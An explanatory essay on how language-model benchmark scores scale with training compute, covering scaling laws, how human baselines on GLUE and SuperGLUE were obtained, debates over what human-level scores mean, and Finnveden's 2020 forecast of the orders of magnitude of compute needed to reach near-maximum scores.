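# Whether scaling brings language models to human level on language benchmarks, and how much more compute each benchmark needs

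## What is being asked, and what does a reader need to know first?

A language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks also have a human score for comparison. In May 2020, OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model about ten times larger than any earlier one of its type. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 alongside seven smaller versions and tested all eight on several dozen benchmarks. On most of these, scores rose fairly smoothly with model size. Some scores came close to human scores, while others were barely better than guessing even for the largest model.

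In 2020, researchers disagreed about how much further scores would rise if models kept getting larger. Bisk and colleagues argued that adding hardware and data was not the way forward, because a recent doubling of model size had raised the score on a test of last-word prediction by only 1.5 percentage points. Brown and colleagues replied later that year that GPT-3 had gained 8 points on the same test. GPT-3 was ten times the size of the previous record holder, so it gained a little over 2 points per doubling, and the two groups disagreed partly about whether that is a lot.

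Later that year, Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* asked by what factor training compute must grow before each group of benchmark scores comes near its maximum. His best guess was that a model with near-maximum scores would still be a lot worse than humans at many important tasks. Whether scores rise predictably with compute is therefore a separate question from whether a human-level score amounts to human-level ability.

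### Tokens, loss and training compute

Before GPT-3 processes a text, software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Brown and colleagues put the average at about 0.7 words per token. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows, across a very large body of text, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more probable. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Training has no separate step for translation, arithmetic or quiz questions.

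The loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it was not trained on, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token, averaged over the text. The loss would be 0.69 if the model gave every correct token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if it gave every correct token a probability of one tenth.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The count is simple enough to do by hand. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out the corrections to the parameters costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to 6. For GPT-3, with 300 billion tokens of training text:

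6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

The developers' table lists 3.14 × 10²³, because the exact parameter count is slightly under 175 billion. Both figures leave out the attention operation, in which the model relates the tokens of a passage to one another. Attention typically adds less than 10%. The GPT-3 paper also uses a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the number of operations that a machine running at 10¹⁵ operations a second performs in a day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years on one such machine.

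Differences in compute this large are easiest to give in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, so "three more OOMs" means a thousand times the compute. All eight GPT-3 models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their compute differs only because their sizes do. It ranges from 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the smallest model (125 million parameters) to 3.14 × 10²³ for the largest, a span of 3.1 OOMs. The two largest models are more than one OOM apart with no measurement between them, which makes it harder to tell how a curve bends at its upper end.

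### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives the loss from the compute, the number of parameters or the amount of data. On their plot of loss against compute Brown and colleagues print this one, with C in petaflop/s-days:

L = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

Multiplying C by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.048), which is 0.895. Each OOM of compute therefore lowers the loss by about 10%, wherever on the curve one starts, and each successive 10% reduction takes ten times as much additional compute as the one before. For GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the formula gives a loss of 1.73, roughly what a model would get by assigning each correct token a probability of 18%. Three more OOMs would bring the loss to about 1.24. Halving the loss would take a little over six OOMs, or nearly two million times the compute.

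The formula cannot hold forever, because no amount of training makes the next word of a text certain. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) therefore uses the form L = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is the loss that no model can remove. The GPT-4 team fitted this curve to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, made the forecast shortly after the main run had started, and predicted its final loss with high accuracy. The 10% rule also roughly holds in recent small-scale work. In the *ArchSpace* (2026) runs for one recent model design, the best loss fell by about 13% from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP and by about 11% from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰. These losses cannot be compared directly with GPT-3's, because the test text differs. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also finds an approximate power law for ordinary language models, which it uses as the reference for a newer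 kind.

Anyone with more compute has to divide it between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the best model size grows roughly as compute to the power 0.71, so ten times the compute calls for about five times the parameters and twice the text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that parameters and text should grow about equally, each by a little over three times for the same increase in compute. Their rule is named after their model, Chinchilla.

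GPT-3 followed Kaplan's earlier rule, with 1.7 training tokens per parameter. Later work supports Hoffmann's rule. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) nearly reproduces Kaplan's rule by restoring particular choices from the original experiments, including a long warm-up at the start of training and a FLOP count that leaves out the model's last layer. In the *ArchSpace* runs, the best model grew 13-fold and its training text 8-fold between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, which is much closer to an equal split than to Kaplan's. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the newer rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 to 4, depending on the model's scale, or at most about 0.6 of an OOM.

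### Why the loss does not give the score

Benchmark scores cannot be read off the loss curve, even though the loss is so predictable. The loss averages over every token of ordinary text, commas and articles included, while a benchmark score depends only on whether the model gets a few particular tokens right. Suppose the probability a model gives the right answer to a question rises from 5% to 30%, while a wrong answer stands at 40%. The model is much better but still gets no credit. A small further improvement then turns the item from wrong to right.

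The formula gives a 12% drop in loss, from 1.97 to 1.73, between the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and the full model. Over the same step, accuracy at adding three-digit numbers rose from under 10% to 80%, but the full model still scored at chance (49.4%) on a yes-or-no test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

So a forecast of scores needs a second curve, from loss to accuracy, for each kind of task. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* fits such curves on the assumption that two GPT-like models with equal loss will do about equally well on tasks, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and the other is large and trained on little. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar two-step forecast that Meta's developers made for their own model. They used compute to predict the loss on the benchmark's correct answers, then used that loss to predict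 accuracy. Extrapolating over four orders of magnitude of compute, they only slightly underestimated the final score of their largest model. It helped that they could also fit the curve from loss to accuracy to older models trained with more compute than the small test runs, whereas Finnveden had no larger models to use.

The score also depends on how the tester puts the question. Brown and colleagues mostly report few-shot results, where the prompt contains worked examples followed by the question. They typically use 10 to 100 examples, as many as fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can take in at once. A one-shot prompt contains one example, and a zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no examples. None of these methods changes the model's parameters. In fine-tuning, the usual method before GPT-3, developers change the parameters by training the model further on thousands of examples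 of the task.

The number of examples in the prompt can change a score a lot. On WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, the full GPT-3 scored 14.4% zero-shot, 25.3% one-shot and 41.5% few-shot, with the same model and the same loss each time. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of answer the test expects, were unlike most of GPT-3's training text. If so, the examples mainly showed what sort of answer was wanted. They also thought one-shot or even zero-shot testing was the fairest comparison with people, who can often do a task from an instruction alone, although few-shot scores rise fastest with model size.

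### What the tests ask

The GPT-3 suite has nine groups of benchmarks. For multiple-choice items, the testers compared the probabilities the model gave each answer rather than asking it to name an option. They usually averaged these probabilities per token so that longer answers were not penalized. For free-text items, the model wrote an answer and the testers compared it with a reference.

One group of benchmarks stays close to the training task, asking the model to supply a missing last word or choose the right ending for a story. In an item from LAMBADA, the last-word test that Bisk and Brown disagreed about, a woman warns her companion about a step cut into the rock ahead. Her next remark breaks off at "there's more than a", and the missing word is "step". Almost any noun could complete that sentence on its own, so the model has to use the earlier lines.

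Closed-book question answering tests whether a model can recall facts without a text to consult. One question in TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, is which 20th-century artist painted "Nude Descending a Staircase". The accepted answers include "Duchamp" and a list of variants, one of which is his pseudonym "R. Mutt".

In natural language inference, the model reads a passage and a claim, and judges from the passage whether the claim is true, false or neither. For Adversarial NLI (ANLI), people wrote such items to fool an existing model. One passage, from a political speech, opens with "We shut the loophole", about a rule under which American workers subsidise the loss of their own jobs. The speaker then complains that others have just passed an expansion of it. The claim is that the loophole is now gone. The right answer is "false", but a reader who goes by the opening words will say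 "true".

The analogies come from the SAT, the American college entrance exam, which dropped them in 2005. In one question, the test-taker must find the pair of words related in the same way as *lull* and *trust*. The answer is *cajole* and *compliance*, since one lulls people into trust and cajoles them into compliance. One wrong option is *betray* and *loyalty*, which are connected with trust but aren't related to each other in that way. Brown and colleagues put this test in a mixed group with arithmetic, unscrambling words and writing news articles that readers try to tell from real ones.

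The remaining groups cover translation, working out what a pronoun refers to, common-sense questions about the physical world, questions about a passage, and SuperGLUE, a standard set of eight language tests.

### How far models have moved since GPT-3

The table places some later models on the compute scale.

| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | OOMs above GPT-3 | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
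| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3.14 × 10²³ | 0 | developer |
| PaLM | 2022 | about 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.9 | parameters × tokens × 6 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | outside estimate |
| Llama 3, largest version | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.1 | developer |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 | outside estimate |

Google's April 2022 model PaLM has 540 billion parameters, according to Narang and Chowdhery (2022) in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*. *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives 1.44 training tokens per parameter, which makes about 780 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's compute. Among the models whose training compute has been estimated by Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, xAI's Grok 4 used the most. Epoch AI estimates that the compute of the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or one order of magnitude every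 17 months or so.

The outside estimates of compute deserve some caution, especially those inferred from benchmark scores. Epoch AI has used this method in several cases where a language model's developer disclosed too little for a direct calculation. The resulting estimates are reasonable for a database, but they can't be used as evidence of how scores depend on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two.

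## What counts as human level on a language benchmark?

A forecast of how much compute a benchmark needs depends on the score chosen as human level. One crowd worker, five workers voting and five experts voting will get different scores on the same questions. Errors in the answer key keep even careful readers below 100%.

### Which people, and how to combine their answers

Taking a majority vote can raise a human score a lot. If five people each answer yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right on 94% of the questions. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because a confusing question confuses several people at once. Voting still matters for a test such as WiC, the yes-or-no test of word meaning on which GPT-3 scored at chance. WiC's human score of 80% is an average over individual annotators, while most human scores in the same suite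 are majority votes.

The human score also depends on the expertise of the people tested. CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, uses a scale on which guessing gets 0 and perfect agreement with the answer key gets 100. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) reports that a majority vote of five crowd workers scored 66.4, while five linguistics PhD students in an earlier study scored 71.3 on a different sample. The best model at the time scored 65.4, one point below the crowd workers and about six below the students.

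The ceiling is the highest score the answer key allows. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found errors in the answer keys of several tests. One question in MultiRC, a reading test, is about what causes changes in the motion of a moving object. The key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false, so nobody who understands the question can match it. Other items are ambiguous. In one, the test-taker must decide whether "women are poorly represented in parliament" follows from the fact that very few women sit in parliament in most Pacific countries. The answer in the key is yes, but a strict reader could object that the claim isn't limited to the Pacific.

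### How GLUE and SuperGLUE got their human scores

GLUE is a set of nine English tests from 2018. Nangia and Bowman measured its human score a year later using crowd workers. For each test, the workers got short instructions and 20 practice questions, and they needed at least 65% on the practice questions to continue. They then labelled 500 questions for each of eight tests and 145 for the ninth. Five people answered each question, and the majority answer counted, except on one test with a numerical scale, where the average counted. The human score was 87.1, compared with 80.5 for Google's model BERT. Nangia and Bowman call their figure conservative because the workers were not experts and had little practice.

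BERT had far more training examples than the workers. On a test of whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, it trained on 364,000 examples and scored 72.1 on one of the two measures, compared with the workers' 59.5. Nangia and Bowman could not work out simple instructions that matched the test's labels, so they suspected that BERT had learned a labelling convention the workers never saw. When they retrained BERT on only 500 examples, its score fell to 51.2, which suggests that much of its lead on this test came from training on the full dataset.

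They also rescored people and BERT on only the questions where all five workers agreed. The human score rose to 93.7 and BERT's to 83.5, so the gap grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. Part of this increase comes from the selection itself, which removes questions that divided people but keeps questions that divided only models. Still, the choice of questions alone raised the human score by more than six points.

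By July 2019, a model had scored 88.4 on GLUE, above the human score of 87.1. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) responded with a harder suite of eight tests. They wanted tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but current models could not, and they dropped candidates on which BERT came close to people or beat them. On one dropped task, PAWS-Wiki, BERT scored 91.9% and their human workers scored 84%. This selection partly explains the large gap between people and models at SuperGLUE's launch.

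For four of the eight tests, Wang and colleagues took the human score from earlier papers. For the other four, they hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk at an average of $23.75 an hour. The workers practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median went on to the main task. The average human score over all eight tests was 89.8. The table shows how each test's human score was obtained, alongside the scores of a version of PaLM fine-tuned for these tests.

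| Test | Task | Basis of the human score | People | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | answer a yes-or-no question about a passage | vote of 5, 100 questions | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| CB | judge whether a claim follows from a text | vote of 5, 100 questions | 95.8 | 94.4 |
| COPA | pick the likelier cause or effect | vote of 5, 100 questions | 100.0 | 99.0 |
| MultiRC | mark which answers about a passage are correct | vote of 4, 166 questions | 81.8 | 88.7 |
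| ReCoRD | fill in a missing name in a news story | crowd workers at $3.60 an hour | 91.7 | 94.2 |
| RTE | judge whether a claim follows from a text | vote of 5, 500 questions | 93.6 | 94.1 |
| WiC | decide whether a word has the same meaning twice | average of individuals, 300 questions | 80.0 | 77.4 |
| WSC | work out what a pronoun refers to | vote of 5, 146 questions | 100.0 | 95.9 |

By 2023, people ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. Declerck and colleagues found that the best systems beat people on six of ten tasks, counting two diagnostic sets outside the official average. One of the six is a gender-bias diagnostic where the listed measure is how often a system's answer stays the same when a pronoun's gender changes. That win means very little because, as Wang and colleagues had pointed out, a system that always gives the same answer gets a perfect score.

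The audit's main criticism is that people and models answered different sets of questions. On BoolQ, the models answered all 3,245 test questions, while people answered 100 of them, or 3%. On a sample that small, a group whose true accuracy is 89% will often score anywhere from 83% to 95%. The best of the five leading systems scored 92.4 on BoolQ, so the data do not show that any of them is better at the task than the workers. Declerck and colleagues also suspect that low pay made people careless on ReCoRD. That is plausible, but ReCoRD differs from the better-paid tests in many other ways, so the effect of pay alone is unknown.

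*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge, asks developers to publish the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. It also asks for any differences between the human test and the model's. Outsiders could audit the human scores for GLUE and most of SuperGLUE because those scores came with much of this information.

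### What a few points can change

The table shows how little it can take to reverse a "pass". Averaged over the eight tests, people score 91.5 and PaLM 92.0. The official averages differ because three of the tests have a second measure. PaLM leads by less than half a point, and its largest advantage is on MultiRC, where the answer key contains errors like the one about mass. If the four MultiRC annotators had scored 86 instead of 81.8, people would be ahead.

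VEGA v2, the top system in 2023, has a larger lead over humans, 1.4 points on the same average. The human score on a single test would have to rise by about 11 points to erase it. Scoring WiC by majority vote instead of by individual annotator could raise the human score that much, but only if the annotators' mistakes were almost unrelated.

Moving the ceiling changes how much of the task seems to be left. Forecasters often convert accuracy to a normalised score, on which guessing is 0% and the ceiling is 100%. On WiC, guessing gets half the answers right, and VEGA v2 scored 77.4. Its normalised score is 55% with a ceiling of 100, 78% with a ceiling of 85, and 91% if the ceiling is the human score of 80. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* puts the ceiling about 5% above the human score wherever a human score exists. That is a reasonable guess, but moving the ceiling by even a few points can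 noticeably change the normalised score.

### Does a human-level score mean human-level ability?

Soon after Finnveden published his extrapolation, a natural language processing researcher objected to its use of human scores. He argued that annotators often disagree because they label sentences without knowing what the labels are for, so they interpret the text or the guidelines differently on hard items. A model that picks any plausible label on such items will look as good as a person, even if it has missed whatever made the item hard. He therefore called the maximum score on these tests a noise ceiling, above which the dataset can't be used to distinguish better models from worse ones. On his view, matching the human score may show only that the annotators were unreliable.

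His main evidence came from natural language inference. Studies had found that annotators disagreed a great deal over the labels, and that some items split them into two groups, each with a sensible reading. He thought models had probably already reached the noise ceiling on the standard inference datasets, yet anyone who tried one of those models for five minutes would find it inconsistent on easy examples. He also pointed to T5, a Google model that was already close to the human score on SuperGLUE after fine-tuning, though this had had little effect on the wider economy.

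He suggested two kinds of test that would be more informative. A contrast set adds slightly altered versions of each item to see whether the model's answer changes when it should. For example, one BoolQ item asks whether Barq's root beer is a Pepsi product and includes a passage in which the Coca-Cola Company bottles it. If the passage were altered so that Pepsi owned and bottled Barq's, the right answer would change from no to yes. In live adversarial testing, people search for items on which humans agree and the current model is wrong. ANLI came from such a search, but its writers were trying to fool earlier models, so GPT-3 was never tested this way.

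Finnveden agreed that beating people on every question anyone could devise would be much harder, but he didn't think a forecast should use that standard. He thought humans and language models work so differently that each will be better at some things for a long time. By the time models are better at everything, they will be far better at most things, and he cared more about when they first pass people at most things. He compared this to chess, where computers beat the best players in the 1990s but teams of a human and a computer could still beat a computer alone. Anyone who waited for computers to be better in every situation would have dated their victory at least 20 years too late.

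He also thought few-shot scores were better evidence than scores after fine-tuning. A fine-tuned model that reached human level on a single benchmark would not have impressed him much, because it could have succeeded with tricks that work only on that dataset. A model that sees at most 100 examples has less chance to find such tricks. If it reaches human level on almost all the benchmarks, it can probably do other tasks of similar difficulty.

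Annotator noise cannot explain every human-level result. On COPA and WSC, the workers' majority vote matched the answer key on every question, so a model cannot reach the human score by guessing among plausible labels. VEGA v2 scored 99.4 on COPA and 98.6 on WSC. Noise is a much stronger explanation for MultiRC and WiC, where people disagreed with about a fifth of the answers in the key.

A model can also score well by exploiting quirks of a dataset, and the evidence on this supports both the researcher and Finnveden. Declerck and colleagues cite studies in which BERT came close to human accuracy on inference by relying on particular words and sentence patterns, then fell to chance or below on items where those cues suggested the wrong answer. They also cite a result for BART, another language model, on the factual questions of WebQuestions. Its accuracy dropped from 76% to under 2% when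 neither the question nor the answer had appeared in its fine-tuning data. The researcher warned about exactly these failures. But the models in these studies were fine-tuned, as was T5, so the results don't refute Finnveden's claim about few-shot scores. BERT's sharp drop on the Quora test after training on only 500 examples fits his claim well.

ChatGPT's results are a further reason to keep the two kinds of score apart. In early 2023, tested without worked examples, it scored 58.0 on COPA, barely above guessing, and 64.6 on WiC. The specialised systems on the leaderboard scored far higher on both, although ChatGPT could do many more things. A high SuperGLUE score was evidently not necessary for being useful. But few-shot scores also have a weakness. The researcher argued that a few examples cannot fully specify a task, so how a model handles unusual cases may depend on the wording of the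 prompt.

Finnveden and the researcher never settled how a benchmark score relates to reliability at ordinary work. Finnveden guessed that 90% on most of these benchmarks would mean at least 99% in everyday exchanges, because benchmark questions are unusually hard and ambiguous. The researcher disagreed, saying that designers choose tasks that are easy to run and leave room for visible progress. SuperGLUE's selection rules support the researcher, since they favoured tasks that were hard for BERT but manageable for most educated adults. Neither man had measurements of the same model on both kinds of question. Three years later, Declerck and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown models to be either better or worse than people at understanding language.

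## How is the number of further orders of magnitude worked out, and what did the first estimates say?

In 2020, two writers on the web forum LessWrong used the scores of the eight GPT-3 models to forecast how much scores would improve in larger models. In *Predictions for GPT-N*, a user called hippke plotted the scores against model size and judged how each trend would continue. Later that year, Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* related score to loss and loss to compute, which takes more work but gives an answer in orders of magnitude.

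### Extending the trends by eye

The simpler forecast covers 63 benchmarks, counting variants of a test separately. For a few of them, hippke formally tested whether a straight line or a curve fit the eight scores better. He judged the rest by eye, and offered all of them only as a rough indication. Eight measurements leave a lot of uncertainty, and the models span only three orders of magnitude in size.

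| Trend as the model grows | Tests |
|---|---|
| levelling off | LAMBADA, HellaSwag, PIQA, OpenBookQA, CoQA, QuAC, RACE, CB, ReCoRD, WiC, translation |
| linear | TriviaQA, WebQuestions, BoolQ, MultiRC, ARC, WSC, SuperGLUE as a whole, words with their letters cycled |
| exponential or polynomial | arithmetic, reversed words, anagrams, words with symbols inserted |
| stepped | ANLI, RTE |
| undecided | SAT analogies, StoryCloze, Winograd, Winogrande, SQuAD, DROP, COPA |

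HellaSwag tests whether a model can predict what is likely to happen next in an everyday scene, PIQA tests whether it can pick the sensible way to do a household job, and ARC consists of school science questions. Where a trend looked straight, hippke extended it to the model size at which the score would reach 100%. The eight data points for the SAT analogies fit both a straight line and a curve that flattens, so that trend could continue or level off. Overall, hippke expected about half of the tested skills to improve little with size and the other half to keep improving.

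The benchmarks labelled "levelling off" had very different results. On LAMBADA, ReCoRD and CoQA, as a commenter pointed out, GPT-3 was already fairly close to the human score or to 100%, so it had little room to improve. On WiC it scored at chance level. A flat trend at chance level is weak evidence about larger models, because arithmetic also looked flat in the smaller models and then improved quickly. Another commenter suggested that more of the flat benchmarks might improve in the same way once models were large enough.

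The straight lines are also doubtful, because accuracy can't exceed the ceiling and so they all have to bend eventually. SuperGLUE's line is especially hard to believe. Of its eight tests, hippke judged three linear (BoolQ, MultiRC and WSC), three levelling off (CB, ReCoRD and WiC), one stepped and one undecided. If the three that are levelling off stop improving, the average can continue in a straight line only if the others improve faster.

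Translation quality is also hard to measure. The usual score, BLEU, measures how much of the model's wording overlaps with a reference translation. One commenter who had used GPT-3 to translate Indonesian and Japanese found that it could adapt dialect, tone and cultural references, which BLEU barely measures. These were one user's impressions, but they suggest that translations could improve even while BLEU scores stay flat.

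In *How many parameters (in billions) is needed to achieve superhuman few-shot performance* (2020), 32 users of the forecasting website Metaculus predicted how large a model would have to be to beat people on SuperGLUE with only a few examples. Their median was 107 billion parameters, with quartiles of 25 and 627 billion. The median is smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and did not beat people on SuperGLUE, so many of the forecasters presumably expected better training methods to make smaller models sufficient. Extending a line through the GPT-3 scores instead assumes that the method stays the same and only the size changes.

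### Why model size is the wrong scale

A more basic flaw in plotting scores against size is that all eight models trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Each model size has an optimal amount of training text, at which no other combination of size and text would reach the same loss with less compute. Under the scaling law that Finnveden uses, explained below, this amount is about 310 billion tokens for the full GPT-3, very close to what it trained on, but about 1.5 billion for the smallest model. The smallest model trained on 200 times its optimal amount, which made it unusually good for its size.

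A line fitted to these scores is therefore too flat. It starts too high because the small models trained on far more text than they needed, so it understates the gain from enlarging the model and the training text together. Under Finnveden's scaling law, for example, a model ten times the size of GPT-3 would reach a loss of about 1.56 if it still trained on 300 billion tokens, but about 1.39 if it trained on 1.7 trillion.

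Finnveden first related benchmark scores to the loss rather than to model size, then worked out which combination of parameters and training text would reach a given loss with the least compute.

### Putting the scores on one scale

Finnveden used GPT-3's few-shot scores and sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories. Eight correspond to groups in the GPT-3 paper. The other three are arithmetic, word scrambling and SAT analogies, which were one mixed group there.

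To compare the categories, he converted every result to a normalised score:

normalised score = (score − guessing) / (ceiling − guessing)

"Guessing" is the score of a model that answers at random or always gives the most common answer. On the inference test RTE, for example, guessing is 50% and the human score is 93.6%. Finnveden sets the ceiling 5% above the human score, at 98.3%, so a model with 70% accuracy gets (70 − 50) / (98.3 − 50), or 41%.

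The people who took RTE score 90% on the same scale, and would score 95% without the adjustment for guessing. Matching people on these benchmarks therefore means a normalised score of roughly 85 to 95%, depending on the test. This is a little easier than reaching the near-maximum scores Finnveden was trying to forecast.

The 5% margin can't apply to COPA and WSC, where people scored 100%. For translation, Finnveden had no good data on the best possible BLEU score, so he guessed 55. He called the normalisation quite rough and said it mainly adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests.

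He then averaged the categories, giving each the same weight. Arithmetic has 10 benchmarks, compared with about 4.5 in a typical category, and performance on it jumped with the largest model. An average over individual benchmarks therefore turns sharply upward at the end, as if progress were speeding up in general. Equal weights remove most of this misleading bend. The disadvantage is that the SAT analogies, a single unusual test, count as much as all eight SuperGLUE tests.

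### From score to loss

Finnveden read the loss of each of the eight models off a graph in the GPT-3 paper and plotted the normalised scores against the logarithm of the loss. Each OOM of compute lowers the loss by about the same percentage, so equal distances along the loss axis correspond to equal numbers of OOMs.

On this plot, most categories rise in fairly straight lines. They also improve at similar rates and start and end at similar heights, which surprised Finnveden, given how different the tasks are. He thought the similarity arose partly because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for current models.

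He extended each trend with a straight line and with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises slowly from 0%, is steepest at 50% and flattens out towards 100%. He expected progress to slow near the maximum, so he thought the straight lines would be too optimistic above 90%. The sigmoids were his median guess. If anything, he thought they would be too pessimistic, because they start to flatten soon and the trend in scores so far looked quite straight.

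Suppose an invented category has a normalised score of 40% at a loss of 2.2 and 60% at a loss of 1.8, roughly the losses of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and the full model. A straight line through these two points reaches 90% at a loss of 1.33, while a sigmoid reaches it at 1.16.

Arithmetic, word scrambling and ANLI did not fit the general pattern. In arithmetic and word scrambling, the smaller models made no progress, while the larger ones improved very fast. A straight line can't describe that, so Finnveden fitted only sigmoids to these two categories. On ANLI, even the full GPT-3 had barely begun to improve. Nearly all the scores were at the level of guessing, so any curve fitted to them would be almost arbitrary, and he fitted neither a line nor a sigmoid. He kept all three categories in the overall average.

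Finnveden thought arithmetic and word scrambling improved suddenly because they are narrow tasks with a trick that a model can apply to almost every item once it starts to learn it. He therefore didn't expect similar jumps across a wide range of tasks, and after seeing GPT-3's results he thought scaling alone was less likely to surprise him very much.

A commenter instead attributed the jump mostly to the format of the input. GPT-3 reads tokens, which don't directly show the letters or digits they contain. To unscramble a word, the model first has to learn the spelling of a great many tokens from indirect evidence in its training text. The commenter predicted that if models received single characters instead, scores would rise much more smoothly and far smaller models would match GPT-3. If this explanation is right, we may learn little from the jump about how other tasks will scale.

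### From loss to compute

The last step is to turn a loss into a number of operations. Kaplan and colleagues had published two scaling laws that could do this. One, L(C), gives the lowest loss a developer can reach with compute C, assuming there is always enough text. The other, L(N, D), gives the loss of a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens until it stops improving. Finnveden used L(N, D):

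L(N, D) = [(N_c / N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c / D]^(α_D)

The constants are N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³, D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³, α_N = 0.076 and α_D = 0.103. Inside the brackets, the first term shrinks as the model grows and the second shrinks as the amount of training text grows. If only one term shrinks, the other soon keeps the loss from falling much further, which is why a tenfold larger GPT-3 would gain so little from the same 300 billion tokens.

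L(C) eventually contradicts L(N, D), although it seems the more natural choice because it predicts loss directly from compute. A model has to process each token at least once, which takes about 6ND operations, so L(N, D) implies a minimum amount of compute for every loss. Under L(C), the amount of text grows much more slowly. The curves cross at around a trillion parameters, and beyond that point L(C) predicts that a given loss can be reached with less compute than the minimum.

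Finnveden thought the most likely explanation involved how many times a model is trained on the same text. Small models need several passes over it to learn what they can. Larger models learn more from each pass and need fewer, and L(C) extrapolates this trend. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because no model can learn from text in less than one pass. If this explanation is right, L(N, D) with a single pass should be the better guide for large models.

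For each loss, he then looked for the values of N and D that make 6ND as small as possible. The result is a pair of simple formulas:

N = 1.35 × 10¹⁴ / L^13.2

D = 4.24 × 10¹³ / L^9.71

With these formulas, ten times the compute allows about 3.8 times the parameters and 2.7 times the text. This split is closer to Hoffmann's equal split than Kaplan's own rule is, although Finnveden arrived at it for a different reason.

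In the invented category, the sigmoid reached 90% at a loss of 1.16. Reaching that loss would take about 19 trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, or 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is 3.6 OOMs more than OpenAI used for GPT-3. The straight line reached 90% at a loss of 1.33, which would take 2.2 OOMs more than GPT-3.

The table applies the same formulas to whole numbers of orders of magnitude. The costs use Finnveden's 2020 price of 2.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, at which GPT-3's training compute costs about $1.3 million.

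| OOMs above GPT-3 | Loss | Parameters | Training tokens | Cost at 2020 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.36 | 2.4 trillion | 2.2 trillion | $130 million |
| 3 | 1.23 | 9 trillion | 5.8 trillion | $1.3 billion |
| 4 | 1.11 | 34 trillion | 15 trillion | $13 billion |
| 5 | 1.00 | 130 trillion | 41 trillion | $130 billion |
| 6 | 0.91 | 480 trillion | 110 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

### What the 2020 extrapolation found

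Finnveden concluded that reaching near-maximum scores would take at least about three more orders of magnitude of compute, at a cost of around $1 billion. He would have been somewhat surprised if 100 times more compute had been enough, but thought that 10,000 times more might be. If developers kept scaling the same kind of model, he thought they would more likely than not get there within five to six orders of magnitude, which would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion at 2020 prices.

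These figures describe the benchmarks as a group, so individual categories could reach human level much sooner or later. GPT-3 did best on the tasks closest to its training, such as supplying a missing word or choosing an ending, and worst on ANLI. The full model's performance was broadly in line with the trend from the smaller models. Finnveden saw no general acceleration, but because the trend was steady, he also thought it was less likely to stop suddenly.

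He expected the real cost to be lower than these prices suggest. Better software would reduce the compute needed, while a shortage of good text might increase it. Taking both into account, he lowered his central estimate by about one order of magnitude, to $10–100 billion. He expected five to ten years of falling hardware prices to reduce the cost further, to $1–10 billion.

The hardware part of this forecast was uncertain because the price of computation had fallen at different rates over different periods. Over the previous 40 to 50 years, it had fallen tenfold every three to four years, but over the most recent 12 years, it had fallen tenfold only once. Finnveden cited a best guess of a tenfold fall every eight to nine years from Ajeya Cotra, who was then drafting a report on when AI might transform society. He thought faster progress was plausible if chips became more specialised.

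A larger model also costs more to use. In 2020, one cent paid for GPT-3 to read or write about 250 tokens, or roughly 180 words. If the price rises in proportion to size, a model about 180 times larger would cost one cent per word. That size corresponds to about four OOMs in the table, and a model at five OOMs would cost about four cents per word. Freelance writers charged 3 to 30 cents per word, so these prices would have ruled out many small jobs for any model that was still worse than people. Finnveden expected better hardware and algorithms to bring the price back below one cent.

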